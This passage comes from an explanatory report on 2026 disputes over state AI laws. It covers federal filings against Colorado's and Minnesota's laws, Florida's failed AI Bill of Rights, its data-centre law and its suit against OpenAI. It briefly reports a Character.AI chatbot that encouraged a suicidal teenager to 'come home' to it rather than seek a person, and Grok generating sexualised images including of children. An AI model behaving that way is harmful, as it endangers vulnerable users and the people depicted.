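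xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the Equal Protection Clause, and that parts of it were too vague. The department argued only equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by a state. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, it made two points. The law held companies liable for unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said would push them to discriminate by race or sex to even out the results. The law also exempted systems that companies used only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department said licensed intentional discrimination.

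The Justice Department did not raise the effects of Colorado's law on interstate commerce, although Trump had complained about such effects in the order. This may be because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private equal protection suit about race or sex discrimination but gives no similar right for Commerce Clause suits. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) described the law as forcing "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies. Florida's package had no rule on algorithmic discrimination, so the department could not have used the equal protection argument against it. The case supports DeSantis's view that the administration was mainly worried about states like Colorado.

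The case gave little guidance on whether the federal argument was sound. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, which xAI would file only after the state finished writing its rules. Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it with a version that uses existing civil rights laws as the standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Federal pressure may have contributed, but the governor and attorney general had already expressed reservations about the law, and legislators had already delayed it.

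Federal officials kept using Colorado as their example. On 1 July the FTC proposed the policy statement the order had required by March. The FTC (2026) said that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had repealed those rules by then, as Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* pointed out.

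### The filing against Minnesota

The Minnesota case is a closer test for Florida because it concerns sexual deepfakes, which Florida also regulates. Minnesota's law, in force from 1 August 2026, bars website operators and software developers from letting users "nudify" photographs of identifiable people, which means creating a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. The state can seek up to $500,000 per violation. The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate passed it 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026).

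xAI sued in the last week of July. It accepted that nudification is harmful but argued that the law was too broad and lacked an exception for parody, as FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reported. In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it.

Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the Justice Department cited Trump's order in the filing. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part was broader than the federal one and would cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that could harm national and economic security. The broader definition is a limited argument against Minnesota's law, because a state law can usually go further than a federal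 law on the same subject unless the two conflict or Congress has ruled out state action.

This filing is the best evidence against DeSantis's confidence. Minnesota's law protects children as well as adults, and the state was responding to a real problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. The department objected to the law's breadth, not to child protection, but it still supported a challenge to a law that protects children, despite the administration's assurances.

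Florida's existing rules mainly punish people who make or share sexual deepfakes, and a 2025 measure called Brooke's Law requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Minnesota instead puts the duty on the company that provides the tool, before anyone creates an image. xAI's objections would therefore apply less well to Florida's deepfake laws. They could apply better to the chatbot proposals, which would also require companies to change their products.

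On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and he left the First Amendment question for later. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department too, and noted that some free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, also thought parts of the law went too far.

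On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put Minnesota's nudification law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported, so it is impossible to tell whether the federal filing influenced the judges. In February the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a law on political deepfakes because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. Florida is in a different federal circuit, so the final ruling in xAI's appeal will not bind courts there. But the pause shows that a company can stop a popular state law for months before any court decides whether it is constitutional.

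In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force, which coordinates its criminal and civil enforcement in cases involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This task force has a different job from the AI Litigation Task Force in Trump's order, and its creation was not a new step against state AI laws.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

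The Commerce Department missed its March 2026 deadlines for listing onerous state laws and setting conditions on the BEAD broadband money. Cooper and colleagues noted that the list was still unpublished on 29 April. Without the list, the department had no official set of states to deny funding.

The department would also have faced legal obstacles. Morrison Foerster explained that the Supreme Court limits the conditions Congress can attach to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition related to safe travel and the pressure was mild. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money to make it expand the programme, and called the threat a "gun to the head".

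Florida would have struggled to show that the BEAD condition was coercive. The state's original allocation was about $1.2 billion, only part of which was at risk, and its annual budget exceeds $110 billion. It would have had a better argument that the condition had little to do with broadband, because a rule about parents reading chatbot conversations has no obvious effect on laying cable in rural Florida. To establish a connection, the order directs the department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks and the AI services that use them.

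Florida's best argument would have been that Congress never authorised the condition. Congress listed permitted uses for the money, such as mapping, connecting community institutions and helping people get online. It also let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, approve other uses that serve the programme's goals. That power concerns how states spend the money and would be hard to read as covering their AI laws. But courts have disagreed about similar conditions. When the first Trump administration withheld policing grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, three federal appeals courts ruled against it and one ruled for it.

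No court had to decide the question for BEAD, because the NTIA kept postponing its guidance. In March it said it needed more time to review comments. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators he expected a plan within two months, and in June the head of the NTIA promised guidance "this summer." On 4 September the agency said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

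Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that up to $21 billion was still on hold in late September, when senators from both parties asked for the guidance. The notice on AI laws had not appeared either. The delay kept Florida from using its share for these purposes, but it also affected states with no AI laws in the same way.

Florida does not seem to have been named as a target. Trump did not mention it in the order, and the Justice Department's two filings concerned Colorado and Minnesota, both with Democratic governors. DeSantis's prediction that the department would not sue was therefore right, though it was never fully tested. The department can challenge a law only once it exists, and the White House lobbied Florida's legislators while his package was still a bill.

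## Whether Florida passed the laws DeSantis promised

Florida enacted one part of DeSantis's plan, a law on data centres, but not the AI Bill of Rights. The state Senate approved the AI Bill of Rights twice by large majorities, but the House never voted on it.

### Two votes in the Senate

Republican state senator Tom Leek filed the plan as Senate Bill 482 on 22 December 2025, eleven days after Trump signed the order. Two committees approved it with no votes against. The Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March 2026, but it died in the House on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026). WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) reported that Representative Alex Rizo had filed a House version but that none of its four committees heard it.

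The Senate's text went further than the December proposal on children's access to chatbots by requiring a parent's consent before a child could have an account with a companion chatbot, which imitates a relationship with the user. It also added rules on AI in schools, but the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did not list the limit on insurers or the ban on AI therapy.

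Chatbot operators would have had to remind users at least once an hour that they were not talking to a person. Caputo (2026) wrote in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate* that companies would have had 45 days to fix most violations before facing $50,000 fines. A platform that recklessly gave a child an account without consent could have owed that child up to $10,000.

The consent rule would probably have made the bill harder to defend in court than the December plan. A platform cannot ask for a parent's consent unless it knows which users are children, and Martinez's University of Miami Law Review article, *Mind the Gap*, listed age verification among the bill's practical and legal difficulties. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group already suing Florida over its social media law for children, opposed the bill in January. Its state policy manager, Tom Mann,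 said it would make compliance harder "without delivering clear safety benefits".

Erin Grall, one of the two Republicans who voted no, thought the bill was too weak. She wanted schools to get a parent's permission before giving a child an AI teaching tool, but the bill only let parents opt out. She later warned that Floridians would "believe that we have taken meaningful action, and we actually haven't" (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

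DeSantis tried again on 15 April by calling a special session for the end of the month, according to AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*. The session was also to cover congressional redistricting and childhood vaccine mandates. Senator Jason Brodeur refiled the text on 24 April, and the Senate passed it 37–1 on 28 April. The House sent it to a subcommittee that day, and it died there on 29 April, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026).

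### Why the House refused

As speaker of the House, Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, decided which bills reached the floor. His main reason was that "the federal government should take care of AI", as he told reporters on 4 March. The House had already taken this position in December, before Trump signed the order. Perez also said in February that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech", according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*.

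Perez also cited the order, saying in a television interview on 19 April that it gave states no mandate to produce "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence" (Caputo, 2026, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*). Florida needed no such mandate, but Perez was free to treat Trump's wishes as a reason not to act. The order could therefore help to stop a Florida bill without legally binding the state.

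On 28 April Perez also gave a procedural reason, saying the House would not take up the policies because there had been "no bills filed on these policies" before the special session began. That was true only of House bills, since Brodeur had filed his in the Senate four days earlier. It also does not explain why the House bill Rizo filed in the regular session did not advance.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. Her outlet, the conservative Daily Signal, first reported the contacts in February. A source close to the House leadership told the outlet that Perez already opposed the bill, and Perez said publicly that the House and the White House were "on the same page". Mitchell also reported similar pressure against child-safety bills in Missouri, Tennessee and Utah.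 That pressure is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's December assurance about child safety. In Florida, the White House may have objected to other parts of the bill, which covered much more than children.

Perez and DeSantis also got on badly. Caputo described the House under Perez as "staunchly opposed to most DeSantis ideas", and the House ignored the governor's vaccine proposal in the same special session. The House and Senate were also fighting over the budget, and other Senate bills stalled. But the feud with DeSantis cannot be the whole explanation, because the House passed a data-centre bill that he wanted.

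About a week before the special session, Perez won the endorsement of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that Mitchell linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The endorsement came more than a month after SB 482 died, so it does not explain the first refusal. It may have given Perez another reason to refuse again in April, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

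Perez's stated view of federal power best explains why he defied a governor of his own party and a nearly unanimous Senate, since he held that view from December until the end of April. White House support probably made this easier for him.

### The case DeSantis and the families made

DeSantis presented the dispute as a choice between voters and technology companies. In a speech covered by Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*, he imagined voters asking House members, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" *Florida House again tanks AI proposal backed by Gov. DeSantis* (Miller, 2026) reports that when Perez refused the bill, DeSantis replied on X within minutes, calling the decision "typical political shenanigans". He complained that "not a single Republican House member" had filed a version.

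Supporters' main answer to Perez was that Congress would not act in time. DeSantis said in March that "big tech won't let Congress do anything", according to WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*. Leek told a committee, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you." Perez said at the start of the special session that he expected federal action soon, but Leek's doubts proved more accurate.

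Megan Garcia, who had joined DeSantis at the Jupiter roundtable, gave the most direct evidence of the harm the bill was meant to prevent. She told US senators in 2025 that her son Sewell had confided suicidal thoughts to a Character.AI chatbot, and that it never suggested he speak to a person but urged him to "come home" to it. SB 482 would have required the company to get a parent's consent for his account and give that parent some control over it. The rule might have helped a family like hers, but only if the platform could tell that a user was a child.

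Another mother who lobbied in Tallahassee blamed social media for her son's death and was suing Meta. Her case supports holding technology companies responsible for harm to children, but it is less relevant to whether chatbots need their own rules.

### The data-centre law

DeSantis did get a data-centre law. The Senate passed its version, SB 484, 37–0 in February. The House replaced the text and approved it 92–16 on 11 March, and the Senate accepted the new version 31–6 two days later, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026). DeSantis signed it on 7 May.

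The law mainly protects other customers from paying for the electricity that data centres use. It applies to any customer that expects to draw at least 50 megawatts at its monthly peak, as Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484 revisions to regulations of large scale data centers* explained. State regulators must make sure that such customers bear the full cost of their service. The Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484 — Data Centers* (2026) lists several other terms:

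- Local governments keep their planning and land-use powers over these projects.
- Large data centres go through a separate water permit process, and officials can make them use some recycled water.
- Utilities may not knowingly supply large facilities that "foreign countries of concern", such as China, own or control.
- The state must commission an independent study of data centres' effects on the economy, natural resources, energy costs and public health.

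DeSantis had wanted more openness about planned projects. Florida already let companies keep such plans confidential for a year and ask for a second. The new law ends the second year for data centres but keeps the first, and state agencies can still sign secrecy agreements with developers. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) cited a report that the House rewrote the bill after its members spoke with the White House. "I think it's good. I think it'll make a difference", DeSantis said at the signing.

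The law fulfilled DeSantis's promise on utility bills and part of his promise on local control. It regulates electricity, water and land but places no duties on companies that offer chatbots. In *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, Turner (2026) described the law as one of two parts of the governor's AI plan and noted that the other, consumer protection, had failed.

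### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida also acted against an AI company without a new law. In April Attorney General James Uthmeier, whom DeSantis had appointed in 2025, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University the year before. The gunman had exchanged messages with ChatGPT minutes before he opened fire, according to Route Fifty.

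On 1 June Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He accused the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's risks and failing to protect children, and said Florida was the first state to sue it, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) reported that the suit has ten consumer-protection counts and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

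On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. These limits would go much further than SB 482, which would have let children use companion chatbots with a parent's consent and did not restrict the development of models. The request is also more open to the objection that one state is trying to govern the whole country, because people everywhere use OpenAI's models.

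The lawsuit is a poor substitute for the AI Bill of Rights. Uthmeier has to prove his allegations, and any order he wins would bind only the defendants, while SB 482 would have set the same rules in advance for every company it covered. Uthmeier himself wanted new legislation, and on 8 September he proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026).

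### States that did pass AI laws

Other states passed AI laws after Trump signed the order. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026, Minnesota banned nudification and Colorado replaced its earlier AI law. ABC News reported that by June, states were examining how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

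Florida was behind on simpler rules too. The Florida Senate staff's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) on the refiled bill noted that Colorado, Maine, Texas and Utah already had laws requiring companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. Texas and Utah, like Florida, have Republican governors and legislatures, so party loyalty to Trump does not fully explain why Florida had no such law.

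Florida was unusual in that the governor asked for AI rules and a legislative leader stopped them. In some other states, according to ABC News, governors had vetoed or derailed broad AI bills because they thought the bills would burden the industry too much.

### After Perez

DeSantis had few chances to pass his AI bill after April. Legislators returned in May to write a budget, but the call for that session did not include AI. The Washington Examiner reported that he attacked the White House in June, but this did not revive the bill.

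The House changed its position after Perez's term as speaker ended in November. Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan (2026) reported in *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* that Perez's successor, Sam Garrison, urged members to treat the dangers of AI as urgent, after the House had deferred to the federal government for two years. Garrison had said in the spring that the state might have to act if Washington did not. Soule (2026) reported in *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* that Garrison and the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, both Republicans, named AI among their priorities for the next two years.

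A Florida Republican operative had told Mitchell in April that DeSantis could wait for Perez to step down and then call another special session on AI. According to Waagmeester (2026), in *Gov. DeSantis renews messaging on special session before he leaves office*, DeSantis reminded legislators on 23 November that governors can call special sessions, but he was talking about Amendment 3, a change to the state constitution that voters had just approved. Legislative leaders had shown little interest in passing laws even on that subject before he left office. Florida still had no AI Bill of Rights in early December.

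On 3 November, Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump had endorsed, won the election to succeed DeSantis. He led the Democrat David Jolly by 50.1 per cent to 48.7 per cent when the Associated Press called the race, according to *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor* (Cameron and Commander, 2026). He takes office on 5 January 2027, according to *Republican Byron Donalds wins Florida governor's race* (Soule and Newborn, 2026).

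On federal preemption, Donalds is closer to DeSantis than to Trump. On the day Florida sued OpenAI, he said he had a "slight disagreement" with the president on AI because "the states do need to lead" in setting rules. He argued that Congress was too slow, saying "It's so difficult getting good policy through that place." But he did not say which rules he wanted, and one of the country's largest pro-AI super PACs had given $5 million to support him in March, as Caputo reported. If legislators take up the AI Bill of Rights in 2027, Donalds will decide whether to sign it.
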